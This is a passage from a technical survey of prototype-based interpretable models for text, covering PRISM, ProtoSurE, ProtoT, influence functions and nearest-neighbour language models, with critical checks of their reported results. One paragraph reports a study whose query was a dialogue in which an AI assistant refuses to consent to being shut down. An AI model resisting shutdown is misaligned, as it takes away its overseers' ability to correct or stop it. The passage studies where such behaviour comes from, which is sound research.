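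*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) introduces ProtoLens, which looks for relevant phrases within sentences. It slides a window, usually five words long, along the text and compares each position with a prototype. A small network uses these similarities to estimate where the best match lies and how wide a span to keep. ProtoLens then encodes the selected span again, measures its similarity to the prototype and passes the similarities for all prototypes to a logistic regression. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of three similar training sentences, so a prototype may not exactly match any one of them.

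Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beat every other model they tested, scoring 90.3% on IMDB against 84.6% for the pretrained model MPNet and 87.1% for ProtoryNet. Neither comparison is convincing. MPNet did worse than a simple word-count model, which scored 87.7%, so the baseline was probably weak. The ProtoryNet figures match those Hong and colleagues reported for the version whose encoder they had not trained further. Their better version scored 91.4%, higher than ProtoLens.

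The meaning of a phrase also depends on its context. In one negative film review, ProtoLens picked out "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matched it to sentences about forcing oneself to sit through a film. The same words could appear in a review by someone who could not stop watching.

*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) can give a text several labels, such as "food" and "location" for a hotel review. It splits sentences at commas and semicolons and assigns each piece to its nearest prototype. A small network predicts the labels of each prototype, and the review receives the labels of all the prototypes its pieces matched. Training alternates between grouping the pieces around prototypes and learning the labels. To explain a prototype, the program finds the nearest training pieces and has Gemini, a large language model, summarise their common theme, so an auditor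 must also trust the summary.

Nareti and colleagues compared these designs on IMDB and on tweets that express one of four emotions. The table gives accuracy in percent. ProtoSiTex uses RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, as its encoder.

| Model | What a prototype stands for | IMDB | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | whole text | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| ProtoryNet | sentence | 88.2 | 72.9 |
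| ProtoTEx | whole input | 92.4 | 75.3 |
| ProtoLens | phrase | 91.1 | 50.6 |
| ProtoSiTex | clause | 96.6 | 84.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | no prototypes | 96.3 | 83.2 |

ProtoSiTex's lead over the other prototype models probably comes largely from its encoder. On IMDB, its accuracy with each of six encoders was within 0.3 points of that encoder's accuracy without prototypes. The hotel reviews, which can each have several of eight labels, were harder. ProtoSiTex matched plain RoBERTa-Large there, with an average F1 of 87.2%, but with Llama 3.2 as the encoder, adding prototypes lowered the score from 84.1% to 78.5%.

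Some of ProtoSiTex's errors come from how it divides and interprets text. A review that praised a "spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls" should have received labels for both the room and the location. The review contains no comma, so ProtoSiTex treated it as one piece and predicted only the room label. It also misclassified the tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger. Nareti and colleagues call their model "semi-interpretable" because people can read the matched examples but can't follow the attention and other learned steps around them.

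### Imitating a large language model

The classifiers above replace a black box, but Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, leave a large language model unchanged and train a second model, a surrogate called ProtoSurE, to imitate its classifications. ProtoSurE uses prototypes to explain the language model post hoc, whereas *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds prototypes into a model that predicts the next token.

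Wei and colleagues collected 2,000 answers from the language model for each dataset and trained ProtoSurE to reproduce them, without using the true labels. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, encodes them with a separate network and compares each one with prototypes. It also receives scores from another post-hoc method that estimate which words influenced the language model's answers. In the paper's illustration, a three-sentence hotel review praises a spotless room, helpful staff and good coffee. The first sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. The other two add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

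Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for Llama 3.2 on encyclopaedia entries to 98.7% for Mistral on hotel reviews. Wei and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead where the surrogate doesn't match the language model. An auditor can detect a disagreement by comparing the two answers, but can't tell from matching answers whether the reasons also match.

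High agreement is weak evidence that two classifiers share the same reasons, because any two accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of texts, even if they rely on entirely different features. Rudin's objection to the linear model of COMPAS applies here too. ProtoSurE also adds up its sentences without regard to order, so if the language model uses their order, ProtoSurE can't show how.

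Wei and colleagues built surrogates with five different encoders, and average agreement stayed between 88.8% and 89.5%. An auditor therefore can't use agreement to tell which of the five latent spaces, if any, resembles the language model's. Agreement also changed little, falling by less than one point, when they left out the information about which words had mattered to the language model.

A more direct test is to delete the sentence that ProtoSurE ranks as most important and see whether the language model's answer changes. It changed in 18.7% of cases on average, compared with 15.8% for integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that scores individual words. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (2026), a later version of the paper, ProtoSurE again did better than the other methods on average. It seems somewhat better at finding influential sentences, which could help an auditor decide what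 to examine. But a sentence about a spotless room can influence the language model even if the model never compares it to anything like a cleanliness prototype.

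## PRISM: a language model that predicts through prototypes

PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling) is a language model with its own prototypes, whereas ProtoSurE imitates a language model from outside. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one), so each prediction is a choice among tens of thousands of classes. *Prototype Language Models*, from July 2026, describes PRISM models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and reports that their predictions can be traced to groups of training texts.

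PRISM's developers work at Harvard and at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. Dan Ley began the project as an intern at Guide Labs, and Julius Adebayo is the company's co-founder and chief executive. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a larger model, and the announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents tracing tokens to training data as a main feature. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of tracing works.

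### From hidden state to next token

PRISM's backbone is an ordinary GPT-style transformer. At each position $t$, it turns the text so far into a vector $z_t$, the final hidden state. A standard GPT-style model multiplies $z_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

ProtoPNet gives each prototype a separate weight for each class, which would make PRISM too large and too slow to train. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, a company post about an earlier version, calculate that 2,000 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 100 million weights. The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes, so it would need more than 800 million, over half as many as the whole backbone has. In a small test, a model built this way also took up to three times as long to reach the same quality.

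PRISM limits the number of added weights by giving each prototype $p_i$ the same format as a hidden state, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest model. The prototypes add 26 million weights to that model, or 1.7%. Multiplying a prototype by $W$ gives a fixed score for every token, and the developers call these scores the prototype's logit signature.

For each position, PRISM computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and every prototype:

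$$c_{t,i}=\frac{z_t^{\top}p_i}{\|z_t\|\,\|p_i\|}$$

It replaces negative values with zero, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. The results are the activations $a_{t,i}$. A weighted sum of the active prototypes gives an approximate reconstruction of the hidden state, and whatever the sum misses is the residual $r_t$:

$$\hat z_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}\,p_i \qquad r_t=z_t-\hat z_t$$

Because multiplication by $W$ is linear, the logits split in the same way:

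$$\ell_t=Wz_t=Wr_t+\sum_i a_{t,i}\,(Wp_i)$$

A reader can see how much each active prototype adds to any token's score. Activations are never negative, but a signature's entries can be, so a prototype can also lower a token's score. As in the EEG model, the closest prototype may not add the most. In PRISM, this is because longer prototype vectors have more weight.

Training minimises four terms. Cross-entropy penalises the model for giving the actual next token a low probability, and a reconstruction term penalises a large residual. The other two terms cluster the $K$ prototypes and the $n$ positions in a batch of text:

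$$L_{R_1}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\max_t a_{t,i} \qquad L_{R_2}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\max_i a_{t,i}$$

The first term pulls prototypes towards the data, and the second pulls the data towards prototypes. Both work as in Li's digit network, but use cosine similarity instead of squared distance. Without these terms, PRISM would learn a sparse dictionary, a set of vectors that are useful for rebuilding hidden states but may not resemble any real hidden state.

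PRISM has no projection step. A position in a training text has only one observed next token, but its hidden state represents a range of possible continuations, so the developers want each prototype to represent a neighbourhood of positions. To check that prototypes stay close to real text, they find each prototype's highest similarity to any position in a long stream of validation text. These highest similarities averaged about 0.94 to 1.00 in the larger runs. A similarity of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, so a prototype can lie near real text without matching any single record. The prototypes in *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) are less closely linked to data, because they are learned communication channels with no tie to particular examples.

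### One prediction taken apart

The developers illustrate the method with a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt is "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and likely next words include "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". The model activates 16 of its 1,024 prototypes, and the illustration shows four of them:

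| Prototype | What it represents | Words it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | idioms and set phrases | bit |
| 76 | practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | care and effort | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | social support | help, love, patience |

Most of the support for "help" comes from prototypes 76 and 497, and most of the support for "bit" comes from prototype 605. The training passages near prototype 884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity. The display combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in one column, so it is incomplete in the same way as ProtoPNet's display of three prototypes per bird.

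Many of these prototypes group texts by what comes next rather than by topic. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, one prototype responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and gives high scores to "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Another responds to "The Riverwalk in San", and its four highest-scoring tokens are "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio" and "Jose". The Riverwalk is in San Antonio, but this prototype scores "Francisco" highest, so it can't explain a correct prediction. The deciding evidence must come from other prototypes or the residual, and ultimately from how the backbone processed the word "Riverwalk".

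Ley and Adebayo found that about 35% of the prototypes in their earlier 1.6-billion-parameter model dealt with word forms and about 20% with grammar. About 7% covered medical and biological language, and about 5% science and technology. An auditor asking why a model gave a piece of medical advice would have to skip many prototypes that represent word endings. The largest model activates up to 32 prototypes per token, so a 100-token answer can involve 3,200 activations. The smaller models trained on web text activate up to 256 per token.

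Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named and described the prototypes based on their top tokens and nearest passages. The developers call these labels a lightweight convenience. They ran no study with human readers, so there is no evidence yet that people can use the prototypes to predict PRISM's output or notice its mistakes.

### An identity when the model runs

The equation for the logits holds for any set of prototypes, including random vectors. The residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave out, so the two parts always add up to $z_t$, as Ley and Adebayo note. Someone could delete every prototype from a trained PRISM model, multiply $z_t$ by $W$ directly and get the same text. This would not work with ProtoPNet, whose last layer receives only similarity scores. PRISM's explanation is therefore arithmetically exact, but the model does not need the prototypes to compute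 its output.

By the same algebra, if a prototype moves during training, the residual changes by the opposite amount and the cross-entropy stays the same. So the prototypes get no direct signal about whether they help predict the next token. They learn from the reconstruction and clustering terms, which also reshape the backbone.

The developers base their case on how little the residual contributes and how training affects the hidden states. They removed each part in turn from models trained on TinyStories. The table compares a plain sparse dictionary with PRISM. "Closeness to text" is the average highest similarity described above.

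| Training | Closeness to text | Loss | Rise without prototypes | Rise without residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering terms | 0.179 | 1.24 | 7.92 | 0.61 |
| Standard PRISM | 0.987 | 1.25 | 8.08 | 0.64 |

Without the prototypes, PRISM's loss rises to 9.3, not far from the 10.8 expected from random guessing among 50,000 tokens. So most of the information about the next token lies in the part of the hidden state that the prototypes rebuild. The residual still matters, because removing it raises the loss by 0.64. This multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 1.9, from 3.5 to 6.6. Perplexity roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

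The plain dictionary produced almost the same figures, so the ablation shows only that a few vectors can capture most of a hidden state, not that PRISM reasons from typical cases. Explanations with fewer prototypes also leave more to the residual. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.95 with at most eight active prototypes, compared with 0.20 with at most 64.

Clustering made a clearer difference to what the vectors represent. For a story about a "big, yummy cake", the dictionary's top contributor favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", while PRISM's favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". PRISM's prototypes also separate contexts more sharply: 26.8% of random pairs of text positions shared no active prototype, against 6.6% with the dictionary. In the last few layers before the output, positions with similar hidden states already tended to share prototypes, which means that training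 had changed the backbone too.

This is the best evidence that PRISM's prototypes are more than labels added to a finished model. But it only covers how the backbone arranges its outputs. The backbone itself is still as opaque as in the image models. The developers suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers but have not yet tried this.

### Adding prototypes to a trained model

If developers could add prototypes to existing language models, they would not have to train new ones. The PRISM developers tried this with an ordinary TinyStories model of 124 million parameters. They kept its backbone fixed and trained the prototypes, the output matrix and, in some versions, a small extra layer before them.

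The loss stayed about the same, but the prototypes lay much further from real text. Their average closeness to text was 0.473 in the best version, which used only the term that pulls prototypes towards text, compared with 0.987 for PRISM trained from scratch. The average similarity of a text position to its nearest prototype was 0.264, compared with 0.869 for PRISM. The added prototypes supplied between 60% and 72% of the positive evidence for the correct token, while PRISM's supplied 94%.

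A fixed backbone can't rearrange its hidden states around the prototypes, which probably explains much of the gap. The experiment does not show whether further training of the whole model would close the gap. For now, an auditor can get well-grounded prototypes only if the developer planned for them before training began.

### Accuracy and perplexity

The developers trained PRISM and plain GPT models with the same backbones on ten billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and Nemotron is a web collection to which the developers added code and scientific text. Accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

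| Training text | Backbone parameters | Accuracy: GPT | Accuracy: PRISM | Perplexity: GPT | Perplexity: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6B | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

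PRISM's perplexity was worse than GPT's in all five comparisons. Its accuracy matched GPT's only for the largest model on FineWeb-Edu, where they differed by a negligible 0.06 points. On Nemotron, PRISM was 2.35 points less accurate. It reached 49.75%, slightly above GPT, only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many as GPT was trained on.

The FineWeb-Edu result at 1.6 billion parameters may overstate how well PRISM compares with the plain model. The paper says the result came from a later, stronger run with different settings from the smaller models. In the December 2025 post, the largest PRISM model had a validation loss of 2.84, or a perplexity of 17.1, and the plain model had a loss of 2.72, or a perplexity of 15.2. The later paper reports a better perplexity for PRISM but the same one for the plain model. PRISM's improvement may be real progress, but the developers would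 have to put the same effort into tuning the plain model to show that the prototypes don't worsen perplexity.

PRISM needs only slightly more computing resources than GPT. At 1.6 billion parameters, it processed text at 97.3% of GPT's speed during training and used 50.9 GB of memory, compared with GPT's 49.1 GB.

### Estimating which training texts mattered

The passages nearest to a prototype illustrate what it responds to. Ley and Adebayo also treat them as the training data that a prediction relies on, which lets them trace a token to its sources in a single pass through the model. But a prototype is close to many text positions, and the nearest few may have shaped it no more than thousands of others did. They may also have had little effect on the backbone.

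Training data attribution usually starts from a counterfactual: how would the output change if the developer had left out one example and trained the model again? Retraining a large model once per example is impossible, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s. The influence of training example $z$ on a query $q$ is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

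The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The score is high when learning from $z$ would also lower the loss on $q$. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse gives a parameter change less weight the faster that change would raise the training loss. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion billion entries, too many to compute in full. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of $H$ from two much smaller matrices.

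In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the dialogue but hardly any meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Such results can suggest where a behaviour came from, but the method must compute gradients for every candidate text, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data.

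### Influence through the prototypes

PRISM makes the calculation smaller by considering only the prototypes $P$ and ignoring all other parameters. The score of a training position $s$ for a query $q$ becomes

$$S(s\to q)=\big\langle \nabla_P L_q,\ H^{-1}\,\nabla_P L_s\big\rangle$$

The next-token part of the gradient for a prototype $p_i$ is

$$\nabla_{p_i}L_s=a_{s,i}\left(W^{\top}\pi_s-W_{y_s}\right)$$

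Here $y_s$ is the token that came next, $W_{y_s}$ is its row in $W$, and $\pi_s$ is the set of probabilities that the prototypes alone would predict. The gradient is zero for every inactive prototype, so PRISM can store a short record for each training position, containing its active prototypes, their activations, the next token and a summary of $\pi_s$. It can then answer a query without running the training texts through the model again.

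The clustering terms also simplify the Hessian. If the set of active prototypes stays fixed, the part that comes from the reconstruction and clustering terms is

$$H=\eta\,G\otimes I+\mathrm{diag}(B_1,\dots,B_K), \qquad G=\sum_t a_t a_t^{\top}$$

The matrix $G$ records which prototypes are active together, $\eta$ is a constant, and each block $B_i$ concerns one prototype. Stronger clustering makes the blocks matter more relative to the links between prototypes. The condition number of the matrix that measures these links indicates how much a calculation can amplify errors. In the developers' test, it fell from about 62 million to 456. A simple approximation that treats the prototypes separately is then more accurate.

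The developers used five query texts to test the method on a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters. The version with stored records found about 80% of the sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%, and ran 470 times faster than EK-FAC on the same hardware. The full calculation, without stored records, was only twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the speedup comes from storing results in advance.

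Ordinary language models can use stored records too. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients of training examples and stores them for later queries. On a small GPT-2 model, it scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 examples in 7 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method that also stores gradients. It also ran on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million examples. The PRISM developers found that randomly compressed EK-FAC gradients had lower recall than PRISM's records of the same size. But the figure of 470 compares PRISM with recomputing gradients for each query, and its advantage over a good cache is probably much smaller.

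A more basic problem is that moving a prototype in the running model doesn't change the logits. Because of the identity in PRISM's output layer, the residual makes up the difference. To get a score other than zero, the developers hold the query's residual fixed. Their method therefore estimates influence in a modified model where prototypes can change the output, and it leaves out any effect a training text had on the backbone. A page about San Antonio may receive a low score even if the backbone learned from it what "Riverwalk" implies. The developers acknowledge that full retraining could also change the backbone, and they call for retraining studies.

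### Why EK-FAC is not the right answer

PRISM's rankings overlap substantially with EK-FAC's. The developers treat EK-FAC as a strong reference method rather than ground truth, with good reason. Grosse and colleagues themselves warn that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. One cause is damping, in which researchers add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped estimate corresponds to a different quantity, the linearised proximal Bregman response, which describes how the parameters would shift if an example counted for less while the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions.

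Two studies from late 2026 tested such methods against known sources. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that support a given fact or grammatical pattern, and examined cases that only the models trained with those sentences got right. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of three methods. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as which city is the capital of a country, only 19% of its top-ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of the latter may have helped the model, since it could learn from them that a city is a common answer. But an auditor looking for the source of a claim would often find a sentence that doesn't state it.

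Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact appeared in only one document, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, only 45% of those documents were among EK-FAC's top 50. BM25, a standard search formula based on matching words, did well throughout, partly because each invented fact had distinctive words.

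Yu and colleagues trace many of the errors to cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero for tokens that the model predicts confidently. With a different loss function and a score based on only the ten most relevant tokens, EK-FAC reached nearly perfect recall on the simpler of their two tasks. PRISM's formula has the same property as cross-entropy. When $\pi_s$ gives nearly all its probability to $y_s$, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so a sentence from which the model learned a fact very well could receive a score near zero.

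Neither study included PRISM. However, Yu and colleagues tested a method that ranks training texts by how similar their final hidden states are to the query's, and it did poorly in every setting. PRISM uses the same kind of similarity to list the passages nearest each prototype. Its training organises the hidden states differently, which may help, but only a test with known sources could show whether the passages it displays are the ones that influenced its predictions.

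### Correcting answers with prototypes

For an audit, it also matters whether changing a prototype changes the model's behaviour as intended. The developers first tried to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. They left the 1.6-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small controller for each test. The controller keeps the model's original score for each answer and adds a weighted sum based on the active prototypes.

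They compared it with the same kind of controller on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained after the model is finished to rebuild its hidden states from a few active features. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to interpret ordinary language models, but nothing ties the features to particular training examples. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Prototype controller | Sparse autoencoder controller |
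|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC Challenge | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Average | +2.72 | +0.32 |

More than half of the total gain comes from ARC Easy. The developers excluded tests with two possible answers from the average because neither controller consistently improved results on them. The comparison also favours PRISM, whose prototypes developed over ten billion tokens of training, while the sparse autoencoder had ten million. A third controller that reads the hidden state directly would have shown how much of the gain requires prototypes.

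The corrections are easy to inspect. For example, the model was asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, and it chose "white light". The controller changed the answer to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colour and brightness and strengthening prototypes for electricity and heat. One of the training passages linked to the strengthened prototypes explains how incandescent bulbs turn electricity into heat. The developers looked up this passage after the answer had changed. It makes the correction plausible but doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it.

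### Suppressing sexual content

The developers also used prototypes to reduce sexual content without retraining. They searched the logit signatures for keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. While the model wrote, they added a correction to its logits:

$$\Delta\ell_t=\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\tilde a_{t,i}\,(Wp_i), \qquad \alpha=-5$$

$S$ is the flagged set, and $\tilde a_{t,i}$ is the similarity before top-$k$ selection, so the correction includes flagged prototypes that were not active. With $\alpha=-1$, the correction would exactly cancel an active prototype's contribution. At −5, it subtracts five times that contribution, which goes further than deleting the prototype and pushes the text away from the topic.

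Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, one written with the correction and one without. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 with the correction. Writing quality stayed at about 1.0 out of 2, the score for text that is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing. In the 555 pairs where the uncorrected text scored 2 for sexual content, the corrected text scored 0 in 475 and never scored 2. With $\alpha=-20$, sexual content nearly disappeared, but writing quality fell sharply.

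These averages overstate the correction's precision. Of the 17,170 texts that scored 0 without it, 2,060 scored higher with it, perhaps because the altered text moved to other subjects. The keyword search also flagged prototypes for general language about gender. One favours words such as "woman", "male", "transgender" and "lesbian", so the correction could suppress health information or a news report about discrimination. The evaluation did not measure this or compare the method with simply lowering the logits of the same keywords.

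The procedure, which the developers describe as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data, corrects only the logits. The backbone keeps whatever it learned from those texts, so anyone with the weights can run the model without the correction and get the original behaviour back.

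## Two other designs for language: the Prototype Transformer and nearest-neighbour models

PRISM keeps its prototypes close to real text, but the Prototype Transformer (ProtoT) doesn't tie its prototypes to examples. ProtoT, which Yordanov and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has prototypes in every layer. Nearest-neighbour language models, which date from 2019, have no prototypes. They leave the network unchanged and look up real passages in a store outside it.

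### Prototypes in place of attention

In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. ProtoT replaces attention in each layer with 32 channels that each keep a running average of what earlier tokens sent to them. Every channel has its own prototype $P_k$, a free vector of parameters.

The write gate decides how a token divides its information among the channels. It compares the token's vector $x_j$ with all 32 prototypes and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

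$$w_{j,k}=\mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\frac{x_j\cdot P_k}{\tau_w}\right)$$

Each channel then averages what it has received, giving less weight to older tokens:

$$m_{i,k}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}\,V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}}$$

$V(x_j)$ is a compressed version of the token's vector, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, is the channel's learned decay rate. In a channel with a half-life of 13 tokens, a word 26 tokens back keeps a quarter of its original weight. Finally, the read gate compares the current token with the same prototypes and mixes the channels accordingly:

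$$r_{i,k}=\mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\frac{W(x_i)\cdot P_k}{\tau_r}\right) \qquad y_i=U\left(\sum_k r_{i,k}\,m_{i,k}\right)$$

$U$, $V$ and $W$ are learned linear maps, and $\tau_w$ and $\tau_r$ control how selective the gates are. ProtoT can update the averages one token at a time, so each new token takes the same amount of compute however long the text is. In a speed test, it became faster than a LLaMA-style transformer (an ordinary one with attention) at about 32,000 tokens.

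### Perplexity and context length

Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT with that transformer and two other designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Mamba carries a running state through the text, and DeltaNet uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The first two columns of perplexities below come from small models with different context lengths. The last column comes from models twice as wide and deep, trained on far more text. Lower perplexity is better.

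| Model | Small, 1,024 tokens | Small, 2,048 tokens | Larger, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 62.7 | 61.9 | 25.8 |
| Mamba | 69.3 | 67.8 | 26.5 |
| DeltaNet | 68.1 | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| ProtoT | 80.7 | 83.0 | 29.5 |
| ProtoT, double width | 70.3 | 70.2 | – |

ProtoT's perplexity at the larger setting was 14% worse than the transformer's. In the small models it got worse when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, although more context should help. This is a problem because ProtoT's main practical advantage is that it can process long texts with little compute. All the information a token receives about the earlier text has to fit into 32 averages, and doubling the width of the model reduced the problem more than doubling the number of prototypes did.

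Another language model, acting as judge, slightly preferred ProtoT's writing to the transformer's. ProtoT's lead of 46 points on the Elo rating scale corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Even the larger models were trained on a collection of only 250 million tokens, a fortieth of the number used to train each model in the main PRISM comparison, so nobody knows yet how ProtoT would compare at a useful size.

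### Naming a channel and closing it

To find out what the prototypes represent, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten validation texts that activated each one most strongly. GPT-5.1 then named the main theme of each set and rated how clearly it stood apart from other themes, on a scale of 1 to 10. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.5. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the LLaMA-style model averaged 5.9, that model's attention heads 5.0, and random sets of sentences 3.2. One prototype, which responds to dates and historical periods, scored 9. Another scored 4 because its ten texts covered seven themes, including Bible lessons and facts about St Patrick's Day.

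The advantage over the sparse autoencoder is small, and the main theme covered about the same share of the texts for both. The test also covers only the strongest activations. Since every token must divide its whole weight among 32 channels, a channel labelled "women" also has to carry content that its label doesn't describe when the text is about chemistry.

A second test checked whether closing a channel affects predictions related to its concept. Yordanov and colleagues closed the write gate of a prototype that responds to text about women and girls. They chose one sentence because it activated this prototype more than any other text did. In that sentence, the probability of the next word being "women" fell from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative drop of 16.6%. In the four other sentences where "women" was a plausible next word, the probability rose twice and fell twice, and the average change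 was close to zero.

Closing a channel for New Zealand worked more consistently, cutting the probability of "Zealand" by 10% on average over four sentences. Yordanov and colleagues also found a prototype for COVID in each of three models trained from different random starts, which suggests that training reliably produces a channel for the concept. But in one of those models, closing the channel lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. Someone who wanted to suppress a topic could not tell from a channel's label whether closing it would make the target word less or more likely. The edits had little effect on the models' other predictions, usually changing perplexity by less than 1%, but most of them also had little effect on the target word.

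ProtoT's explanations match what the model computes more closely than PRISM's do. Closing one of ProtoT's gates changes the prediction, whereas PRISM's residual makes up for any change to a prototype. However, a gate shows only how much a token wrote to a channel or read from it. The content is a list of numbers, and an ordinary feed-forward network processes the result in every layer.

ProtoT provides no link to its training data. Even the texts that illustrate its prototypes come from a validation set that it never trained on. If a channel encoded a harmful stereotype, an auditor would have no training record to look up. ProtoT doesn't strictly do case-based reasoning, because it has no past cases to reuse.

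### Looking up the next word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added actual cases to a trained language model without further training. They ran the model over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At each position they stored a key, which is the model's vector for the text so far, and a value, which is the word that came next. These pairs form the datastore, and the combined system is called kNN-LM, for k nearest neighbours.

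An ordinary language model already does something similar in its last layer. As *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out, that layer compares the context with one vector for each word in the vocabulary, whereas a datastore has one vector for each time a word occurred.

To predict a word, kNN-LM computes the vector $f(x)$ for the new text, retrieves the 1,024 nearest keys $k_i$ and lets each vote for its stored word $v_i$, with closer keys counting exponentially more:

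$$p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y)\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}\exp\left(-\|k_i-f(x)\|^2\right)$$

It then mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction:

$$p=\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}$$

The best value of $\lambda$ on the Wikipedia text was 0.25. One of the paper's examples is a passage about a rugby team that Joseph Warbrick organised, which breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The correct next word is "development". The ordinary model gave it a probability of 0.124. These were the three closest training passages:

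| End of the training passage | Next word | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Warbrick had a lasting impact on the | development | 0.998 |
| Glebe immediately made a big impact on the | district | 0.00012 |
| others contend that his impact on the | game | 0.000034 |

The final probability of "development" is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34. The first passage contributes about 0.25 of that 0.34, so 73% of the word's probability comes from one training sentence that an auditor can read.

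Retrieval lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12, and to 15.79 with a cache of recent words from the test document. Khandelwal and colleagues then trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a datastore of three billion tokens. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion. This suggested that a developer could keep most knowledge in a store that people can inspect.

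### What later work found

Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. For *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's 51% of the time. Retrieval improved predictions for only 42% of test tokens. These gains were large enough to lower the average perplexity, but in a long text the slightly worse predictions for the other tokens cancelled them out. Retrieval also became less reliable when the model searched with its own text instead of human text.

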